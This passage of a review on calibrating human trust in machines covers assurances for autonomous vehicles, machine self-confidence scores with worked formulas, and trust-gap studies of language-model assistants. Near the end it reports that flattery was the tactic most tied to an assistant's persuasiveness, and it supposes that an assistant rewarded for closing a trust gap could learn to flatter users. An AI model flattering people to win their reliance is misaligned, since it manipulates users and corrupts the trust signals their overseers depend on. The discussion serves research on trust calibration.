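In one example, the user tells the robot to start in the central hall, keep its camera on at all times, never use the camera in a restricted area, and avoid the lounge. The hall is a restricted area, so the task is impossible, and the robot lists all four instructions as the cause. The instruction to avoid the lounge is included because the lounge is unrestricted and next to the hall. Without that instruction, the robot could turn on the camera as it moved into the lounge.

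Other tasks are possible only if the environment behaves in certain ways. A robot that must follow the user but avoid the kitchen will fail if the user walks into the kitchen. The software demonstrates this with a game in which the user plays the robot and the software controls the environment. When the user tries a forbidden move, the software shows which instruction rules it out.

With a similar system, the convoy supervisor could find out before departure that their orders conflict. For example, they might order the vehicle to leave by the north exit and never cross the bridge, when the bridge is the only way to that exit. An order never to be caught would be harder to satisfy, because a pursuer that can go anywhere may be able to catch the vehicle whatever controller it uses.

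The proof covers only the assumed environment, and the explanations leave out conflicts that arise from the vehicle's physical limits. Israelsen also objects that the user receives this assurance only when the instructions fail. If the proof succeeds, the robot starts work without explanation, although the user can ask what it is doing and learn its current goal.

Lignos and colleagues tested how well the software understood commands by having 14 people direct a simulated robot that searched rooms and defused bombs. It understood 526 of 559 commands, or 94.1%. That total excludes another 69, including jokes, typing errors and orders the robot could not carry out in the scenario. The researchers did not test the reports about conflicting instructions or measure trust, so the study can't show whether those reports work as assurances.

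Several later projects do more than report the conflict. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017), the robot asks the user to confirm assumptions that would make the task possible. In *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023) had a simulated robot on the International Space Station propose corrections and check them with the user. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* uses simplified versions of a planning problem to find short explanations of why the problem has no solution. The translation can also be wrong, and a proof about a misunderstood instruction is of little use to the person who gave it. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) addresses this with correctness guarantees for the translation itself.

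### Other ways of sorting assurances

A component assurance covers one capability, while a composite one combines several. A single confidence score for the whole vehicle is quick to read, but the supervisor can't tell from a low score whether the problem is in the sensors or the planner. If it is in the sensors, the supervisor could help by reporting where the pursuer is.

Designers create explicit assurances to influence trust. Implicit assurances affect trust unintentionally. Worn tyres or rust holes may make a supervisor doubt the vehicle's planner, even if it is excellent. A missing display can also affect trust, since a supervisor who sees no measure of uncertainty may assume that the vehicle is certain. Users can't tell which features the designer meant as assurances. Israelsen suggests asking operators after a mission to rank the features that affected their trust. If the explicit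 assurance is not near the top, the designer may need to change it.

Most assurances are "telling", meaning the same for every user. A "tutoring" assurance would adapt to a person's experience and teach them over time when to trust the machine. For example, the vehicle could explain every turn during a supervisor's first few missions and later explain only the unusual ones. Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research on tutoring, nor of any machine that observed how people responded to its assurances and adapted. Xu's drone had already come close to this kind of adaptation, and the later armour controllers did too, but none of them was designed to teach people.

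### How much had researchers tested?

The vehicle scenarios are illustrations, not experiments, and in each one the assurance works as the designer hoped. Evidence about whether assurances work has to come from the research the survey covers.

Israelsen's 2017 version sorts that research by whether the assurance was deliberate and whether the researchers considered a model of trust and gathered data from users. Much of the work on interpretable models, visualisation, error prediction and formal proofs is in the group with deliberate assurances but no such data. According to Israelsen, nobody in this group had run an experiment that collected self-reported changes in trust. The designs reflected what engineers thought users needed. Researchers who gathered user data had mostly studied properties not designed as assurances, such as reliability.

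Even the group that combined deliberate assurances with a formal treatment of trust includes several untested proposals. It also includes some useful experiments:

- Chadalavada and colleagues had a robot project its intended path onto the floor. People rated it as more predictable, reliable and transparent than when it did not.
- Kaniarasu and colleagues gave a robot a confidence indicator, which reduced both overreliance and underuse. Israelsen notes that most robots could not supply such an indicator, because they can't measure their own reliability.
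- Wang and colleagues had a robot advise people on whether to wear protective gear. Explanations increased trust when the robot's ability was low, but had no significant effect when it was high.

The last result is a mixed success, because more trust in a robot that performs poorly helps only if people also get better at telling its good advice from bad.

### Why calibrate behaviour?

Israelsen and Ahmed's case for calibrating behaviour rests partly on Dzindolet and colleagues' finding about performance feedback. Israelsen describes two further cases in which trust ratings and behaviour did not match. Wickens and colleagues gave pilots a system that highlighted important data but sometimes made mistakes. Its reliability affected flight results but had no measurable effect on the pilots' trust ratings. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues, a household robot's errors lowered people's trust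 in it but did not seem to affect whether they cooperated with it. A designer who looked only at ratings would have missed the effect of the system's reliability on the flights and overestimated the effect of the robot's errors on cooperation.

However, it is often hard to tell whether someone's behaviour was appropriate. Suppose the vehicle proposes ten plans, seven of them good, and the supervisor approves seven. This would look like perfect calibration even if the supervisor had approved four good plans and all three bad ones, making six mistakes. To notice these mistakes, the designer must know which plans were good.

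Behaviour also reveals little about its causes, so Israelsen accepts that self-reports are still useful. For example, researchers can use them to check whether an assurance aimed at situational normality affects that part of trust.

The recommendation does not fit well with the survey's definition of an assurance as something that raises or lowers trust. Under that definition, the confidence feedback in Desai and colleagues' experiments would not count as an assurance, because it changed people's behaviour independently of their trust. Yet it did what Israelsen and Ahmed want assurances to do. Defining assurances by their effect on reliance, whether or not trust changes, would be more consistent.

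### Later work on self-assessment

Some later work focuses on a single class from the catalogue. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir had a machine reassess its confidence during a simulated delivery when a statistical test showed that its observations no longer matched its predictions. They published a survey of self-assessment methods in 2024, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) developed machine self-confidence further.

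In the convoy example, the vehicle reports its solver quality only before it sets out. Reassessment during the task would address this weakness. If the pursuer appeared in a location the vehicle had rated as almost impossible, the vehicle could warn the supervisor that its earlier confidence no longer applied.

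## A delivery robot that reports its own confidence

A convoy vehicle that reports its confidence to a supervisor needs a way to determine it. Hutchins and colleagues, who introduced the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015, had experts set the levels on their trust annunciator panel. This is manageable for a machine with a few familiar missions, but an expert has to supply new values for every new situation.

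In his 2016 master's thesis, Matthew Aitken proposed calculating the values from the machine's own planning software instead. The resulting framework is called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues specify that this confidence should allow for uncertainty about the world and about the system's own state and reasoning.

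*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* replaces the convoy with a doughnut delivery truck and the pursuer with a motorcycle gang that steals the doughnuts. A dispatcher who doesn't know how the truck plans its route has to decide whether to send it.

### Five sources of confidence

| Factor | Question about the truck | Can software calculate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the command | Has it turned the dispatcher's request into the right goals? | Not in general |
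| Model validity | Do the real roads and gang behave as its model predicts? | Partly, once there are records to check |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this road network? | Yes |
| Expected outcome | If it follows its plan, how good are the likely results? | Yes |
| Past performance | How have it and similar trucks done before? | Not in general |

The more a factor depends on human judgement, the harder it is to calculate. Software could compare the truck's preferences with the dispatcher's, for instance, but *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* identifies no technique for checking whether the truck's model includes everything the dispatcher cares about. If the dispatcher wants to avoid potholes and the model doesn't include them, none of the truck's calculations will reveal the omission.

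### Scoring the expected outcome

The calculation has five steps:

1. The dispatcher or designer sets a standard, which is the lowest total reward they would accept from a delivery.
2. The truck's software works out a policy for the delivery.
3. It simulates the delivery many times under that policy, for example 1,000 or 10,000 times, and adds up the reward in each run.
4. It averages how far the runs exceed the standard, counting any run below the standard as zero. This is the upper partial moment, U. The lower partial moment, L, is the average shortfall, counting any run above the standard as zero.
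5. It converts the ratio U/L to a score between −1 and 1.

The formula for the last step is:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−k × log(U/L))) − 1

The constant k sets how steeply the score changes. With k = 1, the formula simplifies to (U − L) / (U + L). A score of 1 means every simulated run beat the standard, −1 means every run fell short, and 0 means the gains and shortfalls balance.

Suppose the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, gains 1,000 for reaching its destination and loses 1,000 if the gang catches it. With a standard of 0, it has to arrive within ten steps. Here are two invented sets of simulated runs:

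| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 60% arrive after 4 steps (+600) | 80% arrive after 4 steps (+600) |
| Bad runs | 40% arrive after 13 steps (−300) | In 20%, the gang catches the truck after 2 steps (−1,200) |
| Average reward | 240 | 240 |
| U | 360 | 480 |
| L | 120 | 240 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.33 |

For route A, U is 0.6 × 600 = 360 and L is 0.4 × 300 = 120, so the score is 240/480, or 0.50. A planner that maximises average reward would rank the two routes equally. Route B meets the standard more often but has a lower score, because its failures are much worse. The score is therefore not a probability of success, and a dispatcher who reads it as one will make mistakes, such as thinking that route A is more likely to meet the standard.

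It also has a flaw. U minus L always equals the average reward minus the standard, so a wider spread of results moves the score towards zero. That lowers a positive score, as it should, but raises a negative one. A truck that always arrives after 12 steps, two steps late, earns −200 every time and scores −1. A truck with an even chance of arriving after two steps (+800) or being caught after two (−1,200) also averages −200 but scores −0.2, even though most dispatchers would surely prefer the first truck.

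An extension called generalized outcome assessment can deal with this by ranking outcomes instead of adding up points. If the outcomes, from worst to best, are capture, late arrival and prompt arrival, and late arrival is the lowest acceptable one, the late truck scores 1 and the truck that risks capture scores 0.33. Somebody still has to choose the ranking and the lowest acceptable outcome, and a poor choice will produce a misleading score however many runs the software simulates.

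### Solver quality

The outcome score takes the truck's plan as given. But an onboard computer has limited time to plan, so it may look only a few moves ahead and miss a better route. In one simulation on an easy road network, the planner stopped before finding a good policy, and the outcome score was −1. A dispatcher who saw only that score would probably have blamed the roads rather than the planner.

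Israelsen and colleagues compare solver quality to an athlete's ability and the outcome score to the state of the game. A good athlete may be in a match that is already lost, and a poor one may be too naive to judge how the match is going. Likewise, the outcome score is reliable only if solver quality is high.

To measure solver quality, engineers first run a slower, stronger planner on many practice networks. They train a model to predict the average and spread of its rewards on networks it has not seen. Before a delivery, the truck simulates its own plan and compares the results with that prediction:

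q = ± √(difference in average reward / range of rewards in training) × H

H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two reward distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The sign is positive if the truck's planner has the higher average. The square root keeps a trivial difference in reward from looking important just because the distributions are narrow. The software then converts q to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the truck's planner is as good as the stronger one:

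solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5q))

Suppose the stronger planner would average 500 points and the truck's planner averages 200, both with a standard deviation of 300, and rewards in training ranged over 4,000 points. Then H is 0.34, q is −0.09 and solver quality is 0.77. The published formula divides q by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5, which would give a solver quality of 0.99. This must be an error, because the accompanying text describes a score that levels off when q is near 1 or −1, and the published formula stays close to 1 even there.

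Tests on two simulated networks show why the comparison is useful. With 13 intersections, planners that looked at least 6 moves ahead did about as well as the reference planner, which looked 9 ahead. With 45 intersections and a reference planner that looked 25 ahead, planners that looked 7 or 10 ahead did far worse. A truck that worked well in a small town could therefore warn its dispatcher that its planner was not good enough for a city. Oddly, a planner that looked only 1 move ahead scored 0.83 in the larger network. Planners that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead may have lost points for loitering because they detected enough danger to wait.

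The prediction of the stronger planner's rewards is rough. In the delivery example, it uses only the number of intersections and how reliably the truck goes where it steers. It leaves out where the gang starts, so a truck that starts near the gang could get a low solver-quality score because the task is hard, even though its planner is fine.

### Does the report help a dispatcher?

Israelsen tested both scores in a doctoral study with 255 paid online participants. Each saw a series of maps and decided whether to send the truck or cancel. One group saw the outcome score, another saw solver quality, a third saw both and a control group saw neither. The software converted the scores to a simple verbal scale.

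In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020), the dispatcher gains one point for each successful delivery, loses one for each capture and loses a quarter of a point for each cancellation. If p is the chance of success, sending the truck scores 2p − 1 points on average, which is better than cancelling whenever p is above 37.5%. The best dispatcher would therefore sometimes send a truck that was more likely to fail than succeed.

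In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) write that the reports had a strong positive effect on people's scores, a weaker positive effect on their reported trust and a negligible effect on how long they took to decide. The group that saw both reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. Israelsen and Ahmed say each person made 40 decisions, while McGinley and Ahmed say 30. Neither paper gives numerical effect sizes, so the benefit is hard to compare with that of other assurances.

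The study didn't include a group that saw just a probability of success. Points depended only on whether the truck arrived, so people would have needed little information beyond that single figure. It might have worked as well as the two scores, or better.

### Why trust need not rise much

The truck was equally capable in every group. If the reports had made people trust it much more, some of that extra trust would probably have been unwarranted, unless people had trusted it too little to begin with. A dispatcher can do better just by learning which deliveries to cancel.

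Suppose that 15 of 30 deliveries have an 80% chance of success and the other 15 have a 20% chance. A dispatcher who can't tell them apart sees a 50% chance each time, sends the truck on all 30 and scores 0 on average. A dispatcher with accurate reports sends it on the 15 good ones, which earns 9 points on average, and cancels the rest, which loses 3.75, for an average total of 5.25. Both dispatchers can correctly believe that the truck would succeed half the time overall, but the second has what Lee and See call better resolution.

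*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* takes the small rise in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration. That is plausible, but a questionnaire that was bad at detecting changes in trust would produce the same result. The improvement in people's decisions is better evidence. Researchers could get even better evidence by asking people before each delivery how much they trusted the truck, then checking whether trust rose and fell with the chance of success.

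### Later experiments

People might decide more carefully just because they see a confidence rating, even if the rating is meaningless. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested this in 2022 by comparing FaMSeC reports with randomly generated ones. A later experiment used a physical robot so that people could see the consequences of success and failure. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* reports that both experiments had findings similar to those of the delivery study. This makes it less likely that the benefit comes merely from seeing a report.

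Most supervisors also have finer control than a choice between sending and cancelling. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people could change how much of the driving a robot did itself. The robot either reported its confidence before a group of navigation tasks or reported nothing. Someone who saw a low rating could steer more themselves instead of giving up the task.

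In 2021, Ingram and colleagues showed people an image classifier's confidence values and found that this did not increase their trust, which depended largely on the classifier's accuracy. One possible reason is that the values were the classifier's own class probabilities, which are often a poor guide to whether it is right. Designers should want trust to follow accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the display was useless. But it suggests that people who can see the results for themselves may pay little attention to a stated confidence.

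In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues calculate self-assessments differently, by having a robot check whether the assumptions behind its design hold before, during and after a task. This could catch a problem that a simulation leaves out, such as a slippery floor. However, a complex robot's design may depend on more assumptions than anyone can list, and a false assumption doesn't always affect the result. A follow-up by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, adds a second model to assess the robot's self-assessments.

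### When the robot's own model is wrong

FaMSeC doesn't need to estimate anyone's trust, so it avoids the questionnaires that OPTIMo and the table-clearing robot depend on. An engineer can add it to any planner that can simulate its own results. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* takes generalized outcome assessment beyond road networks, applying it to an uncrewed aircraft with several targets, and finds that the reports capture changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the mission's main outcomes. FaMSeC would be much harder to add to a robot that learned its behaviour by trial and error, without a model of the task.

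A weakness of this score is that the simulated runs come from the robot's own model. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes a scenario in which high fuel prices lead the gang to ambush trucks instead of chasing them. If the truck's model is still based on a chase, the truck might calculate an 80% chance of success for route B and report 0.33. If the ambush cuts the real chance to 40%, with the same rewards for success and capture, the correct score is −0.50. Solver quality would not reveal the error, because the stronger planner uses the same mistaken model. Reassessing confidence during the delivery could reveal it, but only after the dispatcher has sent the truck.

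Engineers can measure this kind of overconfidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. If a truck predicts 80% and succeeds half the time, its score is 0.34. If it predicts 50% instead, its score is 0.25. A truck that predicts 10% and succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.09, even though it fails nine deliveries in ten. The score measures how accurate the truck's confidence is, so the dispatcher still has to decide whether the truck is worth sending.

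Even an accurate report can fail if the dispatcher misreads it. "Fair confidence" could mean an even chance of arrival, or a likely arrival with a small risk of disaster, and the software cannot detect which meaning the dispatcher understood. McGinley and Ahmed proposed a more detailed display for a simulated lunar rover, on which supervisors could inspect the predicted rewards and see how the confidence rating changed with the standard. They also planned to record which parts of the display people used. A robot could also detect when supervisors repeatedly send it out despite low confidence, but it would then need some model of the user.

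## Language-model assistants: measuring the trust gap during a conversation

A delivery truck does one job, and its dispatcher finds out whether the goods arrived. Someone using a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT may ask about a contract, a rash and a spreadsheet in the same hour, and the assistant may be reliable on one and poor on another. Its mistakes are as well written as its correct answers, and the user often never learns which answers were wrong.

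*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that last problem matters. Students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. The questions were hard to judge unaided. A separate group of students got 47% of them right, when guessing between the two options would give 50%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

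Users usually don't ask an assistant for its evidence. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used software to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable answers in real chatbot conversations. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Some users may have checked elsewhere, which the conversation records would not show.

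### How CRiDiT estimates the gap

CRiDiT (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust) is an attempt to track trust and trustworthiness together during a conversation. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built it into a chatbot and had 15 people use it, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks.

The estimate of human trust starts from a questionnaire, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After each response, the participant accepts or rejects it and rates its reliability, its predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task is. The ratings get about 15% of the weight. The other 85% goes to a score based on the participant's choices so far:

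behavioural score = (acceptances + 2 × base rate) / (acceptances + rejections + 2)

The base rate is the score before any choices. With a base rate of 0.5, someone who has accepted four responses and rejected one scores 5/7, or 0.71. Another rejection lowers that to 0.63. The score is the same kind of average as in Guo and Yang's model, but it counts the person's choices instead of the machine's successes.

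CRiDiT's "human trust" therefore mostly measures reliance, and trust and reliance can change independently. *PaperTrail* (2026) is an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an assistant's answer. In a test, people using it reported less trust in the model but did not rely on it significantly less.

To score the machine's trustworthiness, CRiDiT divides a total weight of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". The score is the "trustworthy" weight plus half the "undecided" weight. Every session began with 0.85 on "trustworthy" and 0.15 on "undecided", which gives 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models.

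After that, the evidence came from a researcher whose role the participants did not know about. Before the model answered, the researcher could add text to the participant's prompt, for instance to inject a flaw, and then record the event as good or bad with a severity from 0 to 1. For a flaw of the highest severity, the software assigns weights of 0.504 to untrustworthy, 0.054 to trustworthy and 0.442 to undecided, and multiplies them by the existing weights. The conflict between the two sets of evidence has a weight of 0.428 (0.85 × 0.504), which the software splits between trustworthy and untrustworthy in the ratio 0.85 to 0.504. The new weights are 0.699 for trustworthy, 0.235 for untrustworthy and 0.066 for undecided, so the score drops to 0.73. Ding and colleagues chose the starting weights because these gave plausible results in pilot tests; they did not derive them from data.

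The last step is a subtraction:

gap = human trust − machine trustworthiness

A gap above a set threshold counts as overtrust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as undertrust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, because the designers wanted a faster response where the risk was higher. The screen shows a warning to check the output in cases of overtrust, and a message that the system generally performs well in cases of undertrust. The researcher could also instruct the model directly. The plan was to have it explain its limits in response to overtrust and correct a flaw in response to undertrust.

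### One legal session, step by step

The participant in this session had no legal background.

| Step | What happened | Human trust | Machine score | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Undertrust |
| 3 | First injected flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Undertrust |
| 4 | Participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Overtrust |
| 5 | Second injected flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Overtrust |
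| 6 | Participant reacts | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Overtrust |
| 8 | Model corrects a response | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Calibrated |
| 9 | Participant spots an inconsistency in the correction | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 | Undertrust |
| 10 | Participant has seen an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 | Calibrated |

The first flaw made the participant look better calibrated, although they had learned nothing and the assistant had got worse. The gap at step 5 is large partly because CRiDiT updates the machine's score before the participant sees the response, but updates the human estimate only after the participant rates it. Any reaction to a flaw therefore appears one step late.

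### How people reacted to flaws

The 15 sessions produced 144 logged steps and 25 drops in the machine's score. In 16 of the 25, the human estimate did not change, even though the interface displayed the machine's score. Among the non-experts with financial tasks, trust rose by an average of 0.053 after such drops.

Some of this may come from logging errors. Under the published formula, every acceptance or rejection should change the human estimate at least slightly, so a change of exactly zero in 16 cases suggests that the software sometimes carried an old value forward. The participants may also have missed the flaws, which would fit what Jones and colleagues found when there was no feedback.

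The on-screen warnings had little visible effect. When a warning appeared without any instruction to the model, human trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. The gap was outside the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, and people tend to stop noticing warnings that appear this often. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the lowest rate of alerts (64%, compared with 82% for the financial tasks) because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller.

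Corrections narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the researcher used them, while supplementary explanations narrowed it on only one of four. The result for corrections was almost guaranteed, because the researcher recorded each correction as good evidence, which raised the machine's score. A corrected answer is better for the user, but the result doesn't show that anyone's trust became more accurate.

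Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the system, not of its users. A deployed assistant would have to do automatically what the hidden researcher did by hand, and they say that few research testbeds even connect all these parts.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A score of 0.925 on a test is an average over its questions. Suppose a model gets 99% of the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones, and one question in six is hard. Its average is 92.5%, but someone with a hard question should expect the model to be right 60% of the time. A lawyer's question about a particular dispute did not come from the test, so even the 60% may not apply.

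The starting score also predetermined the result. The participants' initial trust ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all 15 were in "undertrust" before the assistant had answered anything. The scoring of the questionnaire's privacy and risk items should have been reversed but wasn't, so participants who worried more about either got higher trust scores.

Evidence about the same kind of task would be a better starting point, but open-ended answers are hard to score. A legal analysis can reach the right conclusion but cite a case that does not exist and overlook a relevant statute. How much each defect matters depends on whether the reader wants a rough idea or a document to file in court. CRiDiT's participants tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended tasks but not wrong calculations or imprecise sources, and a single score can't reflect that difference.

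An assistant can't easily supply the missing number itself. The delivery truck calculated its confidence by simulating deliveries, but a general assistant has no comparable simulation of an employment dispute. Engineers can use the probability the model assigned to each word, but a word can have a low probability just because the sentence could be phrased well in several ways. They can also ask the model how confident it is, but models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

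Ding and colleagues suggest that a future version could report no calibration state until it has enough evidence. This would be easy to build and would have prevented the false readings at the start of every session.

### Experiments on overreliance and underreliance

Controlled experiments avoid the scoring problem by using questions with known answers. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

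One group got plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the model's less probable words highlighted. A fourth got the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Accepted bad advice | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
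| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to increase underreliance, though not significantly. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice accepted, and no intervention did so for the jars. Withholding the final figure for the jars cut the share of bad advice that influenced people from 85% to 57%, but raised the share of good advice they ignored from 9% to 33%.

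Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. At face value, the percentages for the logic questions imply that highlighting raises the share of correct decisions from 55% to 57% when half the advice is right, but lowers it from 64% to 53% when 90% of the advice is right.

The reminder worked over two logic questions, but Bo and colleagues expect that people who see it constantly may learn to ignore it. CRiDiT's very similar warning had almost no visible effect.

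Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested visual signs of uncertainty on 192 people with no medical occupation. Each participant saw answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. People accepted 52% of the wrong answers and rejected 17% of the right ones when they saw no sign of uncertainty. These figures were 55% and 23% with a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, 52% and 18% with a diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step, and 57% and 11% with shading on uncertain words.

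The shading significantly increased agreement with the model overall, so it probably reduced underreliance but increased overreliance somewhat. The diagram led people to search the web less often (for 25% of questions, down from 34%). None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate. People may have relied on the detail instead of checking, although the uncertainty figures came from the same model that made the errors.

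Another option is to tell people about a model's weaknesses beforehand. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged 15 predictions by a skin-cancer classifier, a much narrower system than an assistant. Some were told in their introduction to the classifier that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction a lot. Of the five kinds of introduction, only this one reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the classifier's performance. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The study did not measure whether people followed the classifier, so it gives no figures for overreliance or underreliance.

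Underreliance can be a larger problem than overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right.

### Which parts of the older models still apply

Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance applies to assistants at least as well as it does to pumps. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously. Showing users more accurately how reliable an assistant is may do little to change reliance that comes from convenience.

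Specificity, which means that trust varies with the function in use, matters even more for an assistant because it has so many functions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering invented facts had not changed their trust, and some described trusting an assistant for minor questions but not for important ones. Soh and colleagues' model, which has a separate level of trust for each task, fits this pattern better than CRiDiT's single number. But they worked with a short list of household tasks, and an assistant would have to judge how similar any two questions are.

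Models that update trust after each success or failure work only if the person sees the outcome. They may work where feedback is quick, since people in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned from it. Without feedback, a model that updated on the assistant's actual record would predict a loss of trust that never happened. Okamura and Yamada's warnings depended on knowing how reliable the drone was, and there is no equivalent figure for an assistant's reliability on an arbitrary question.

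Unlike a pump, an assistant can also argue for its answers. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an assistant persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. An estimator that treats each acceptance as a sign of trust counts acceptances produced by flattery the same as those produced by accuracy. If designers rewarded an assistant for closing a trust gap like CRiDiT's, it could learn to flatter people whenever their trust was too low.

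Designers can provide the missing feedback for some tasks. An assistant that writes code can run it and show the user whether it passes a test. But someone who asks whether to settle a lawsuit may wait months for the outcome, and even then won't know how the alternative would have turned out.

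## Why the models have been hard to turn into system behaviour

The designer of a language-model assistant usually can't say how reliable the assistant is on a particular question. Designers in the other eight cases lacked different things, as the table comparing all nine shows. In the table, "closing the loop" means that a machine estimates something about the person and changes its behaviour as a result.

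| Case | Meaning of trust | Measure | What the designer or machine can change | What the method optimises | Loop closed? | Tried on another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shops | Beliefs about a seller, or willingness to depend on it | Questionnaire | Seals, guarantees, pages | Nothing | No | Bookshops and a legal advice site, in separate studies |
| Juice plant | Expectation that the machine will perform | Ratings; use of automatic mode | Display | Nothing | No | A cockpit, without pilots |
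| Guide robot | Attitude shaped by robot, person and setting | Questionnaire; whether people follow | Route, sign, messages | Nothing | No | Virtual and real buildings, with different results |
| Running estimates | Hidden number from 0 to 1 | Takeovers, button presses, ratings | Speed and steering | Accuracy of the estimate | In Xu's drone | Each model on one kind of task |
| Table-clearing robot | Hidden level from 1 to 7 | Questionnaire; interventions | Order of objects; deliberate failures | Task reward | Yes | Method reused for driving |
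| Armour adviser | Hidden state, high or low | Acceptance of advice | Amount of information | Time lost and response time | Yes | Driving, without a test on drivers |
| Convoy vehicle | Willing dependence on a machine | Behaviour, backed by self-reports | Seven classes of assurance | Nothing | No | Illustrations only |
| Delivery truck | Attitude, not modelled | Questionnaire; decisions to send | Confidence report | Nothing about the person | No | A physical robot and an aircraft |
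| Language-model assistant | Score built mostly from acceptances | Choices and ratings | Warnings, explanations, corrections | A small trust gap | Partly, with a hidden researcher | Hiring, finance and law, five people each |

The drone, the table-clearing robot and the armour adviser estimated people's trust and adapted to it without a researcher's help. All three reduced trust to one hidden quantity, which they inferred largely from whether people intervened or went along with the machine. No machine in the table uses the richer accounts of trust, which include faith, benevolence and structural assurance.

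### Faith has no sensor

The operators in Muir and Moray's study could rate their faith in the pump, but a controller can't collect a rating while the operator is busy, and nothing on the control panel corresponds to faith. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues raise the same problem with predictability and dependability. They also cite a review by Kok and Soh, who argue that several popular models of trust lack empirical support and are hard to match to existing measures.

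Israelsen and Ahmed, following McKnight and Chervany, treat distrust as distinct from low trust because it comes from emotions such as wariness and fear. A supervisor who has never seen the convoy vehicle drive and one who has seen it crash might both reject its plan. A single scale from 0 to 1 could give them the same score, even though the first may only need a demonstration and the second will want to know what has changed since the crash.

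Engineers often work with quantities they can't sense, though, such as the convoy's pursuer. A construct is usable if it affects something observable. Rempel and colleagues described faith as going beyond the evidence to situations that have not come up yet, so a car could record whether a driver leaves the automation on the first time the car enters fog. That would help to separate faith from predictability, which people judge from familiar situations. But each driver would provide only one such observation, so the estimate would rest on very little data. None of the models in the table uses this kind of measurement.

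### Inputs that a designer can't set

In Gefen and colleagues' survey, a customer's feeling of being protected had the largest coefficient for trust. Lee and Moray's equation uses performance and faults as inputs. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that these inputs tie the equation to the original experiment, since anyone applying it to another machine would have to redefine both.

A designer can still use such an equation to decide when a machine should act. For example, the pump's controller could show the operator the settings it would have chosen, but only during the few trials after a fault when the operator is wary.

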